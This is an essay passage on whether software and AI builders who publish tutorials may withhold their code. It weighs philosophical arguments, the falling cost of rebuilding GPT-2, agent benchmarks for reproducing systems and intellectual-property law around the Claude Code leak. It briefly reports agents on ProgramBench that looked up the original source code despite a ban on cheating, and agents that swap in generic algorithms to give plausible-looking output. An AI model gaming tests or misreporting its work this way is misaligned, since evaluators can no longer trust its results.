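Programmers often argue that they deserve to limit copying because they are attached to their programs. In the GNU Project's *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman summed up this feeling as "I put my sweat, my heart, my soul into this program". He replied that the same programmers will usually sign over all their rights to a large company for a salary, and that their attachment then vanishes.

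That is a fair reply to programmers who do sign, but some people stay attached to their work. Becker's example is Robert Kearns, who fought to establish his rights to the intermittent windscreen wiper. He argues that a society which teaches people to stake their identity on original work owes some help to those who come to depend on it. He concedes that this gives less to tough-minded people who don't much care what happens to their work. The argument also leaves open what kind of help the more attached people should get, and for many builders public recognition might be enough.

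### Whether the return includes control over copying

A person can deserve a reward without deserving the particular reward she wants. In "Justifying Intellectual Property" (1989), the philosopher Edwin Hettinger argued that it is a mistake to conclude that someone deserves to own the thing that makes her deserving. Pay, prizes and public thanks are rewards too. The Acton Institute (2007), defending intellectual property, quotes his view that how much of a product's market value its makers should receive "is a question of social policy". Becker reaches a similar conclusion about whether excellent work earns property rights, noting that the British have an honours list and that a country can name an invention after its inventor.

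Becker also supplies the best reply. A fitting return is one that the recipient can accept as good, so a builder who sincerely insists that she can accept only control has given the public some reason to grant it. But Becker also requires that she still want control after considering all the alternatives, and that granting it not burden other people more than her work burdened her.

LetItDo's maker would probably fail the first of these tests. The maker planned to open the code once the product made money, and so seems to have wanted control over copying as a way to get paid. Comeau's complaint was about credit. A builder who refused every offer of money and recognition because she wanted nobody else to run her program would have a purer case. The second test would still be a problem for her, because she would be denying many people something they could use at no loss to her.

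That last point is the basis of a deeper objection. Hettinger asked why one person should have exclusive use of something, such as a program, that everybody could use at once. In 2001 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin turned this question into an argument, reconstructed by Chatterjee, against Lockean intellectual property. Locke allowed people to take things out of common ownership because nobody could use them otherwise. An apple, for example, does no one any good until a particular person may eat it. But people can use ideas and methods without owning them, and get more use out of them when everyone shares them. So Locke's reason for private ownership doesn't apply to them.

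Chatterjee answers that Shiffrin assumes new works are taken from the common stock. A builder who writes a new program takes nothing that other people already had, as long as they remain free to write the same program independently. Nobody else then has a claim that competes with hers, so she doesn't have to prove that private ownership is necessary.

Shiffrin would probably respond that new works should join the common stock as soon as they exist, as a sign that everyone has equal standing. Chatterjee doesn't think equality requires this. Someone who has promised to water Erick's plants can treat everyone as an equal without watering everyone's plants, because Erick has a special claim. Similarly, an author has a special claim on what she has just written.

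Shiffrin and Chatterjee disagree less about what happens after publication. Shiffrin imagines a person who cuts off some of her hair and throws it onto a beach. She could stop people from touching the hair while it was on her head, but once she has deliberately thrown it away, it is hard to see how owning herself lets her control what passers-by do with it. Chatterjee agrees that an author's claim gets weaker once her work has spread, though she thinks a pirate who sells copies still wrongs the author.

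This disagreement matters a good deal for the tutorial. Code that the builder has never shown anyone is like hair that is still on her head, and she has her strongest claim to it. When she publishes a lesson, she throws part of the system onto the beach. She can still object if someone steals her files, but the design that she has just explained to the public is much harder to keep hold of. On Chatterjee's view she never had a claim against people who worked out the design for themselves. (Chatterjee is testing how well Locke's theory fits, and she thinks that his theory of property in general is implausible.)

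Builders may be entitled to withhold code even if they don't deserve to limit copying. The philosopher Lynn Sharp Paine replied to Hettinger in 1991, and C4SIF's *Hettinger v. Paine* (2022), from a site critical of intellectual property, reproduces the philosopher Adam Moore's summary of their exchange. Paine argued that privacy and autonomy give people a right to decide whether to disclose the ideas and plans in their own minds. She accepted that this right might justify nothing beyond trade secrets. That still supports much of what the tutorial's defenders want, because a builder may keep her code private as long as nobody is entitled to demand it. Step 2 is the stronger claim that her work gives her a say over what other people copy.

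Paine's reasoning suits an individual with an unpublished program. It is less convincing for a company's repository, which may be the work of hundreds of employees rather than one person's private thoughts. Stallman would also object that a builder who sells an app has already disclosed something. She has given her users a program they can run but can't study or change, and he thinks this takes away their control over part of their lives.

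David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, had an office next to Stallman's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and argued with him about this for about two years before giving in. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls Stallman's position that software encapsulates knowledge, so a company that hides its software hides knowledge. Siegel now applies the point to AI, though he still thinks proprietary software has its place.

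Stallman tells users "You deserve free software", and says they deserve to learn how it works and to hire someone to fix it. Users have usually done nothing to earn the source code, so he means that they have a right to it as free people, much as they have a right to speak. Such a right can outweigh what a builder deserves, but it doesn't show that she deserves nothing. How much it weighs depends on what users lose when the source code is withheld, and a good tutorial would give them back some of that.

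Credit has the best support among the things a builder might deserve. Even Comeau's readers, whom he encouraged to borrow, could be expected to say where a design came from. Pay comes next, if the work benefited other people. Control over copying has the least support, and the argument for it is strongest when the builder has published nothing.

### Whether a viewer earns her copy

Becker's article gives some support to the view that builders earn rights in exchange for their effort. He points out that several people can independently create the same thing, and that being first doesn't make anyone more original, so they all deserve the same. He concludes that the first author must be ready to share whatever rights she receives with anyone who later creates the same thing independently.

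Someone who follows a tutorial did not arrive at the result independently, though. Becker calls labour original when the product's causal history begins at least partly with the worker. A medieval scribe did hard and useful work, but the text he copied came from somewhere else, as does the code that a viewer retypes from the screen.

It's different if a viewer learns the design from the video and then writes her own code. Becker distinguishes the fine structure of a work, such as the exact words of a novel, from its coarse structure, such as the plot. The viewer created the fine structure of her program, but its coarse structure is still the builder's. Similarly, the programmers who rewrote the game Handmade Hero in Rust or Go earned credit for their code, but not for the game's design.

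The developer who rebuilt Chiang's portfolio by hand is a good test of the idea that doing the work earns someone the right to copy. That developer did the work, and Comeau still counted the result as a copy. The effort may have earned the developer some skill and the right to say "I coded this", but it didn't earn credit for the look of the site.

Someone who thinks the viewer's labour earns her the copy could cite Locke, who never required labour to be original. A person can own an apple by picking it without having invented apple picking. But hard work doesn't make every copy legitimate. A person who steals the only manuscript of a novel and spends six months copying it by hand has not earned the copy. If the tutorial's viewer may keep what she builds, it is because the builder published a lesson and invited people to follow it. That invitation would cover viewers regardless of how quickly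 they worked. Unless the builder had said otherwise, it would also cover someone who had a coding agent do the typing.

So the barrier is the better reading, and the argument has to rest on step 4. If rebuilding becomes easy, the builder can't rely on the idea that everyone who rebuilds the system has earned a copy.

### A system made mostly of other people's open code

Suppose a builder writes 2,000 lines that join 200,000 lines of open source code into a voice agent, so that she wrote about 1% of it. Hettinger's objections are strongest in a case like this, because he stressed that everyone who thinks or invents draws on earlier work, and that part of a product's value belongs to the people who did that work.

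The Acton Institute answers that earlier contributors can get their due in a free market, through whatever terms they agree to. Programmers who release open source code have set their terms in advance. As Petkov says, permissive licences have always allowed anyone to take a project, replace a part and ship the result. So these programmers have no grounds for complaint if the builder sells her agent without its source, as long as she keeps to the licence.

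But they gave everyone else, including her competitors, the same permission to use the 200,000 lines, so she can't claim to deserve a limit on who has them. Her claim covers the 2,000 lines she added and the decisions behind them. Those may still be worth a lot, because lines of code are a poor measure of what someone has contributed. If the 2,000 lines came out of a year's testing on awkward phones, they could be the main reason anyone would choose her agent over the free parts.

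Becker's principle also applies to what the builder owes. Upstream authors benefited her when they had no duty to, so they deserve a fitting return, and what is fitting depends on what they would accept as good. Those who chose a permissive licence asked for little more than acknowledgement, and a free tutorial might be generous repayment. But if they chose a licence that requires people to share their changes, they asked for code, and a video lesson isn't the return they wanted, even where the builder has found a lawful way to withhold the files.

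### A system whose code an AI wrote

If the builder described what she wanted and an AI model wrote every line, Becker's account of authorship still fits well, though he wrote it long before such models existed. He holds that an author must intend to make the thing and form her own idea of it as she works, and that this idea must play a substantial part in producing it. A cobbler is the author of a handmade shoe, but an assembly-line worker probably isn't, because her idea of the whole shoe has little effect on how it turns out. The designers of the shoe and of the line are both authors too.

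A builder who types one sentence and accepts whatever comes back has very little claim to the code, because she contributed only the idea for the app. Her legal claim may be weak too, since *When Code Writes Itself*, by the lawyers Fredrick Tsang, Rajiv Patel and David Hayes, says that copyright may no longer arise automatically when AI writes software. Most serious builders do more than this. They choose the architecture, test each version and reject what doesn't work. Like an architect who designs a house without laying bricks, they are authors of the system's coarse structure, even if the fine structure came from the model. langs made this distinction when another poster suggested that the project might be vibe-coded, replying that an AI had written some of the code, but that the architecture and the algorithm were made by hand and were the parts worth protecting.

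Sharing a tutorial instead of the source code would protect the wrong part of this kind of builder's project. She would be explaining the design, which is her own work, and withholding the files, which the AI wrote and to which she has a weaker claim. A complete tutorial for langs's project would have to teach the algorithm, and a viewer could then ask an AI model to write new files.

Petkov would disagree with part of this, because he thinks that a model can write code but can't identify a company's problems, and that finished code records its users' needs in detail. On that view, files that an AI wrote while the builder corrected it for a year contain a great deal of her knowledge, and she has a real stake in keeping them private. But a complete tutorial would then have to reveal the knowledge she had the best claim to protect, just as one for LetItDo would have to include its phone test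 results.

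## How hard it is to rebuild a system without its code

Step 4 of the argument for the tutorial is a prediction that rebuilding the system will take enough effort to keep the number of copies small. Anyone rebuilding it has to write the code, and if the system includes a newly trained model, they also have to pay for the computing power to train it. If the system is a harness that runs on a rented model, they only have to write the code.

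The best-documented case of the computing barrier is GPT-2, because outsiders have been rebuilding it ever since OpenAI withheld it in 2019.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, but released only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news stories, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

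*The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce its results. The company hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own model with 1.5 billion weights within months. He estimated that it took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. He spent so little money because Google lent him the machines through a free research programme that didn't require formal qualifications. Leahy announced that he would release the model on 1 July and invited people to argue him out of it. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers didn't change his mind, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. Leahy came to think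 that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

Leahy's copy also turned out to be much worse than he had believed. *Addendum* reports that it scored 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3 on three text-prediction tests, where lower is better, while OpenAI's model scored 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5. He suspected that even the smallest GPT-2 wrote better text. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he wrote that he "simply didn't have all the details of what they did". He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he decided to stop there.

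Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got further, although neither had worked on language models before. As they and their colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*, they started from the published code of Grover, a similar model by other researchers, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had published little about how it cleaned its training data, and the students tried to reach its researchers without success. So they made their own dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran, and they put the weights online. Google provided the computing power, which they valued at about $50,000.

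The Brown students published after OpenAI's August release, so OpenAI's withholding kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for at least six months. By the time OpenAI released its full-size model, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "motivated actors can still replicate results", because the company had already described the model and released smaller versions.

Neither attempt suggests that withholding the files is much of a barrier when the method is explained. Leahy failed because he lacked details that a reproducible tutorial has to supply. The Brown students got many of these details from another group's open code. The $50,000 price mattered less than it might have because a large company was giving away computing power.

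### How fast the price fell

Most people who might want to rebuild a model can't borrow a cluster from Google, so the price still matters. Andrej Karpathy has helped show how it has changed. In *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, a four-hour video from June 2024, he builds the smallest GPT-2 and trains it overnight, using some settings from OpenAI's later paper on GPT-3. He spends more than half an hour on making training faster, and the chapter headings list the time per training step as it falls from 1,000 milliseconds to about 90.

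Karpathy's program llm.c could already train the smallest GPT-2 model in 90 minutes for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). Later in 2024, Karpathy used the same program to train the full-size model in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

In January 2026 Karpathy did better still with nanochat, a small program that covers every stage of making a chatbot. His target was GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests. He reports in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that a model trained for 3.04 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips scored 0.2585, against 0.2565 for GPT-2. At $24 an hour for the machine, the run cost about $73. He estimates that OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

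The record kept falling. The costs below for March 2026 assume the same $24 an hour.

| Date | What changed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original run | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | full-size model trained with llm.c | 24 hours | $672 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat's first record | 3.04 hours | about $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | better training data | 2.02 hours | about $48 |
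| 9 March 2026 | improvements found by an automated research program | 1.80 hours | about $43 |
| 14 March 2026 | further automated improvements | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The last entry comes from RepoPilot, a service that summarises code repositories. The other 2026 entries are from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where a win can be narrow. Karpathy repeated the 4 March run seven times, and three of the seven models scored below GPT-2, though the average was slightly above it.

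The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 589. If it fell by the same factor *r* each year, then *r*⁷ = 589 and *r* is about 2.5, so each year's cost was about 40% of the previous year's.

The same figure can be used to calculate how long someone with a given budget would have had to wait. After *t* years the price is $43,000 / 2.5ᵗ. It reaches $1,000 when 2.5ᵗ = 43, so *t* = ln 43 / ln 2.5, or about 4.1 years. Someone with $1,000 would have had to wait until early 2023, and someone with $10,000 would have had to wait about 19 months.

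The actual cost fell less steadily than the formula implies. The formula gives about $440 after five years, but Karpathy paid $672, so $1,000 may have been too little for somewhat longer than four years. The evaluation group METR (2026) also cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach that puts the total reduction in cost at about 75 times, rather than 600. Over seven years that is a factor of about 1.85 a year, and at that rate someone with $1,000 would have waited about six years.

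Much of the saving came from people publishing their work. METR classified 77 successive records in a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which 36 contributors cut the training time of a small model from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, compared with 3.0 for ideas that contributors adapted and 1.6 for ideas they invented. A builder who withholds her own code can't stop other people's published improvements from making her model cheaper to rebuild every year.

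Karpathy's results are weaker evidence about tutorials than they look, because he publishes the code as well as the lessons. *build nanoGPT*, the repository for the 2024 video, contains the program at each stage so viewers can follow every change. The code for nanochat is under the permissive MIT licence, and one script runs the whole process. People who spend $48 to train their own GPT-2 are mostly running Karpathy's files. With only the video, they would need more time and would probably have several failed runs.

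### Why frontier models need not follow the same curve

The calculation applies only to the cost of reaching a fixed, older level of ability. The most capable models, called frontier models, have become more expensive to train because developers keep making them larger and training them for longer. Tom's Hardware put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2024 that models then in training cost $1 billion. Even if the cost of training a $100 million model fell by a factor of 2.5 every year, someone with $1,000 would have to wait more than twelve years to train it, and few people would want the model by then.

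It also may not fall at that rate. METR warns that training 124 million weights is probably very different from training 100 billion or more, and that tricks which help at small scale may not help at large scale. Some do carry over, such as Muon, a training method that came out of the speedrun and was used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Karpathy found that some settings had to be retuned even between small models of different sizes. The people who rebuilt GPT-2 also knew roughly what OpenAI had done, whereas most frontier developers now say little about their data and methods.

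Computing power is a high barrier for an individual who wants to rebuild a frontier model, but a much lower one for a well-funded company, which may already have the chips. The makers of the best open-weight models had no tutorial to follow, yet their models are only months behind the closed ones. A tutorial from a leading laboratory would greatly help only the few viewers who could compete with it.

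### Rebuilding from a description

For most programs, the barrier to rebuilding them is labour, and AI agents now do much of that work. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether agents can rebuild a system from its description. It gives an agent one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without the authors' code, so the agent has to write its own and run the experiments. A grading model then checks the work against a long hierarchical list of small requirements, which OpenAI wrote with the papers' authors.

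In early tests, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students reached 41% after 48 hours of work.

Scores have since risen a lot on an easier version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks whether the code implements the paper's method but not the results of the experiments. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *ReproAgent* that PaperCoder scored 45.1, DeepCode 73.5 and their own system 73.7. These numbers aren't comparable with the 21%, because an agent can write code that looks right and still fail to get the paper's results. For example, Hu and colleagues warn that an agent can replace the paper's algorithm with a generic one and still produce a program that runs and gives plausible output.

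They explain that agents fail because a paper describes its main algorithm and measurements but seldom lists the software's default settings or the habits its authors picked up from earlier projects. ReproAgent recovers some of these details by searching the public code of related work that the paper cites, whereas a complete tutorial would include them.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest test of step 4. It covers 100 papers from a leading 2025 conference. Four agents each tried once to reproduce one central result from every paper, using whatever its authors had released.

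| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| code and data, no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| no code, though the data is public | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Missing code seems to make a large difference, though the three groups contain different papers, and the ones without code may have been harder for other reasons. The table also shows that even with the code, data and weights, the best agent failed on more than half the papers.

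The agents often gave up too soon. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time allowed, and in 63 of the 400 runs the main error was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Better models might overcome these faults fairly quickly. Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do.

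People do much better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original code. He tried different papers and used a different standard of success, but his record suggests that a good description is often enough for an expert willing to spend the time.

Agents have also struggled with physics papers. *PRBench* (2026) gave them 30 tasks that researchers at Peking University chose from 11 subfields. The best system scored 34% overall, and no agent completed a task from beginning to end. The agents understood the methods fairly well but got the numbers wrong.

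### Rebuilding from the finished program

If the builder sells her program, a rival may not need a description of it, because anyone can install it and watch what it does. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well an agent can rebuild a program this way.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 working programs with their user documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agents could run each program any number of times and had to write a new one that behaved the same. Half of the originals had more than about 8,600 lines of code. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of the tasks.

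Results were much more favourable on MirrorCode, a benchmark made by the research group Epoch AI with METR, in which agents rebuild 25 programs so that the output matches exactly. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. One task took 19 continuous days and cost $2,600.

A more typical success cost far less. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimated that the same job would take a person two to 17 weeks. At $50 an hour and 40 hours a week, that work would cost $4,000 to $34,000. Clark also quotes the benchmark's makers, who say that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

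Differences in budget partly explain why Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode and almost nothing on ProgramBench. ProgramBench stopped each attempt after six hours, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program. MirrorCode also let agents see and run some of the tests as they worked, so they could find what was still wrong. ProgramBench hid all of its tests, and a program lost full marks if it failed even one of hundreds. Since visible tests help agents rebuild a program, tldraw had good reason to make its tests private.

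Both benchmarks may overstate how well agents would do with a private system. ProgramBench uses open source programs, whose code the models may have seen in training. When Yang and colleagues made the agents write in a different language from the original, Opus 4.7's scores dropped noticeably, though some other models improved. When they allowed internet access but forbade cheating, reviewers flagged between 20% and 36% of the attempts by three of the stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code, which it couldn't do if the code were withheld.

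But Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and these scores have been rising quickly. A builder deciding today whether to withhold her code should expect next year's agents to be better.

LetItDo's maker expected that a competitor would need weeks to rebuild it without the code, but MirrorCode suggests that a modest program with clear, checkable output may take only days. A voice agent on a phone is harder to rebuild because it has to operate other companies' apps on many different handsets, and a rival can't easily write an automatic test for whether it ordered the right groceries.

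### Getting the code out of the video

Rebuilding a system is even easier if the tutorial shows the code on screen. In 2016 the computer scientists Shir Yadid and Eran Yahav built ACE, a tool that extracts source code from programming videos. Teachers usually type as they talk, so each frame shows only part of the program, and ACE joined the fragments from many frames. Text-recognition software also misreads characters, so ACE corrected the errors by choosing the words and lines most likely to occur in real code. Yadid and Yahav tried it on 40 Android tutorials from YouTube and reported high accuracy. A later tool, psc2code, added a first step that discards frames with no readable code.

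This undermines the case for a tutorial that makes viewers retype everything. People make errors when they copy code by hand, but software can check its reading of a line against the many frames that show it. A viewer can also give a coding agent the transcript and some screenshots, ask it to fill the gaps, and have it run and correct the program until the errors stop. Withholding the files would therefore hinder viewers who follow the lesson by hand more than those who automate the copying.

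The builder could show diagrams and explain her decisions instead of displaying the code. The viewer, or the viewer's agent, would then be working from something like a very good paper. No published benchmark gives agents a complete tutorial of this kind, so nobody knows how much better they would do. They would probably do considerably better than 15%, because the tutorial would contain the details that papers omit, and the builder would have checked that a person with the stated skills could finish it.

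### Quick rebuilds of closed agents

Outsiders have rebuilt some harnesses within days. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs, but did not release the agent's code. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into the next round. Within about a week, the engineer Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve, an open source program that works the same way.

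Sharma tested OpenEvolve on one of DeepMind's own problems, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635, and OpenEvolve reached 2.634. That result is impressive for a system rebuilt from a paper, but it covers only one problem, and a good answer was already public, so Sharma could tell when the system was working.

In February 2025 a team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, gave itself 24 hours to build an open version of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The result was useful but clearly worse than OpenAI's agent, answering 55% of the questions correctly on a common test of AI assistants, compared with 67%.

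These rebuilds were quick because the harness is a small part of the agent. Most of the agent's ability comes from the language model, which anyone can pay to use. Systems that need their own training take longer to rebuild. Outside groups needed months to produce rivals to AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model for predicting how proteins and other molecules fit together.

A rebuild can also be much smaller than the original. The database developer who writes as Ayende compares OpenClaw, an agent that connects to chat and email services, with an alternative, NanoClaw. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, and NanoClaw has about 500. When a NanoClaw user wants to connect a new service, an AI model adds the code for it. In this case a competitor didn't need to reproduce most of the original program, so withholding its source code would have protected very little.

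### What a quick rebuild leaves out

In *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, Ayende argues that such rebuilds are worth less than they seem. The main example is vinext, which the internet company Cloudflare made in about a week by having AI rewrite Next.js, a popular open source framework for building websites. Cloudflare called the result highly experimental, though some of its customers were already using it.

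Within days, people found several critical security holes in vinext. Some repeated flaws that the Next.js developers had already fixed in the original. According to Ayende, Cloudflare had to pay rewards to people who reported problems, and its customers were at higher risk in the meantime.

Cloudflare ended up with the old mistakes even though Next.js is public and it could have read the corrected code. Someone who rebuilds a program from its behaviour is in a worse position, because a security fix usually makes no difference to an ordinary user. She could watch the program for weeks without learning that the fix was there or why it was needed. A tutorial would help only if the original developer remembered to explain the fix.

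A compiler turns source code into instructions that a computer can run. Anthropic's AI-written C compiler can compile the Linux kernel, a very demanding program, but the software it produces runs much more slowly than the output of the standard compiler, GCC. Ayende thinks that many of the AI-written compiler's problems come from its basic design, and that making it ready for serious use would cost about as much as writing a compiler in the usual way.

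This argument is about early 2026, and AI agents have since improved at both finding faults and writing code. It also applies mainly to software that has to be reliable. A company choosing a web framework should care about years of fixes, but someone who wants a free voice agent to order groceries may accept one that sometimes fails. If enough customers accept that, an unreliable rebuild will still take sales from the original.

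Step 4 therefore holds mostly for systems that don't suit a tutorial. Frontier models are hard to rebuild because of the computing power they need, and mature programs because of their size and the many small corrections in them. Neither fits into a video that viewers could realistically follow. Agents can already rebuild the systems that do fit, such as a harness of a few thousand lines, for tens or hundreds of dollars, and a good tutorial makes the job easier. The builder can make rebuilding harder by leaving out the awkward details, but then the lesson is incomplete and she has not shared what she owes under step 3.

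A small amount of work can still deter some people from copying. Only one of the three developers who copied Brittany Chiang's portfolio rebuilt it by hand. If Chiang had kept the code private, the other two might not have copied it. Withholding code may be enough for a builder who mainly wants to avoid careless clones, but it gives her little protection against a competitor who wants her customers and can spend a few days rebuilding the system.

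## What copyright, trade secrets and licences let a builder keep

If rebuilding a system takes little effort, a builder who wants to limit copying has to rely on the law. Copyright, trade secrecy, patents and licences protect different things, and a public tutorial affects each differently. Most of the important cases come from the United States.

### Four legal tools, applied to a tutorial

In the US, copyright arises automatically when a person writes original code. It protects the wording of the code but not the ideas or methods behind it. In the leading software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an Altai employee had copied a competitor's code. Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, describe how Altai locked the code away, excluded that employee and had other programmers write a replacement. A federal appeals court set aside the parts dictated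 by efficiency or outside constraints before comparing the two programs, and found that the replacement didn't infringe.

The European Union's Court of Justice also held, in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), that copyright does not cover what a program does. World Programming had built a compatible product by studying how SAS's software behaved, without seeing its source code.

A builder keeps her copyright when she publishes a tutorial. It covers the recording and any original code on the screen, so a viewer who retypes that code is making a copy and needs permission. Inviting viewers to code along presumably gives them permission for personal use, but it's less clear whether they may sell the result, so the builder should specify. A viewer who learns the design and writes her own code usually hasn't copied anything that copyright protects. She still runs some risk, because US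 courts compare the detailed structure of programs as well as the code itself.

Trade secret law can protect the method itself, but only while it stays secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the information must be valuable because other people don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act allows people to discover a secret independently or by taking apart a product they bought. A public tutorial ends the secrecy of whatever it shows. The repository may still hold secrets that a viewer doesn't need, such as plans for new features.

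A patent comes closest to the bargain that the tutorial's defenders want. A US applicant must describe her invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In return she can stop others from using it, generally until 20 years after she applied, even if they thought of it independently. US law lets her apply up to a year after her own publication, but under the European Patent Convention, posting the video before applying would normally rule out a patent.

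Most harnesses would be hard to patent. The method must be new and not obvious, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), US courts have rejected many software patents as claims to abstract ideas. A project that depends on one original algorithm, such as the one langs described on Hacker News, has a better chance than an agent that combines existing parts.

A licence gives people permission to use the files on certain conditions, so it binds only those who need that permission. Handmade Hero's licence set terms for buyers of the code, but a viewer who learned a technique from the free recordings didn't need a licence to use it in her own game. A builder who sells access to a course can also make students agree to a contract, but it won't bind people who never signed up.

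| Tool | What it protects | After a public tutorial | Can it stop someone who writes new code from the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | the wording of the code, and the recording | continues | usually not |
| Trade secret | valuable information that the owner keeps secret | ends for whatever the video shows | no |
| Patent | the method described in the patent's claims | available only if she applies in time | yes |
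| Licence | use of the files | applies to people who use the files | no |

A builder who publishes a tutorial, keeps the repository private and has no patent can still forbid others from publishing stolen or leaked files, and from reposting her video or distributing the code it shows in ways she hasn't allowed. But she can't forbid a competitor from learning the design from the video, writing new code and selling the result.

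### The Claude Code leak

A leak at Anthropic tested how well these tools protect a harness once outsiders have the files. On 31 March 2026 the company released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a debugging file it had meant to keep private. According to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes a competing agent, the file pointed to a publicly downloadable archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

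Anthropic called the leak of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The leak exposed the harness but not Claude's weights. Readers of the code found a three-layer memory system and 44 switches for unreleased features. They also found decoy tools, which Anthropic had added to spoil any data competitors might collect from Claude Code to train their own models.

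Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies without first going to court. Its notice listed one repository and nearly 100 forks, according to Ars Technica. But GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, because Anthropic had alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed in the same way. Many of the 8,100 were legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. (The 8,100 in the title is the number of repositories, not notices.) DMCA notices to GitHub in 2025 affected about 18 repositories each on average, according to GitHub figures cited by Jenkins (2,661 notices and 47,288 repositories).

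The takedowns removed many of the direct copies, but competitors who had read the plans still knew them. Anthropic might have a trade secret claim against someone who used the leaked material. Gregg and Koustenis think such a claim would depend on whether Anthropic's security was adequate overall and whether the company acted promptly. It acted promptly, but a similar accident had exposed the source of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, which would make it harder to argue that the company had taken reasonable care.

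Meanwhile the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to port the core features of Claude Code to Python. Jin published the result as Claw Code, which received 100,000 stars on GitHub within a day. Anthropic's notices covered only direct copies, so the rewrite stayed online.

*Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026) warns that the Python version is not yet a full replacement for the original and has fewer working parts. Most of the Python files it describes list the original's commands and tools or print summaries of the port. Claw Code is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent can rebuild half a million lines of code in a night, although several reports said that Jin had rewritten the whole program overnight.

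### Whether the rewrite was a clean-room rewrite

Jin called Claw Code a "clean-room Python rewrite". In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and writes down what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the BIOS, the software that started up IBM's personal computers. Separating the teams provides evidence that the second team didn't copy.

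Claw Code was not a clean-room rewrite by that definition. According to its description, the work ran "from reading the original harness structure" to a working Python program, and Jin had studied the exposed code. The repository also held the leaked files at first, and even after Jin removed them, it included a command for checking the port against a local copy of the original. Gregg and Koustenis add that it doesn't matter whether Jin read every line, because the AI system that wrote the new code had the old code as its input.

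This doesn't prove that Claw Code infringes copyright. A programmer can read a program and then write another that uses only its ideas. But Jin would have to defend the rewrite without the evidence that a real clean room provides.

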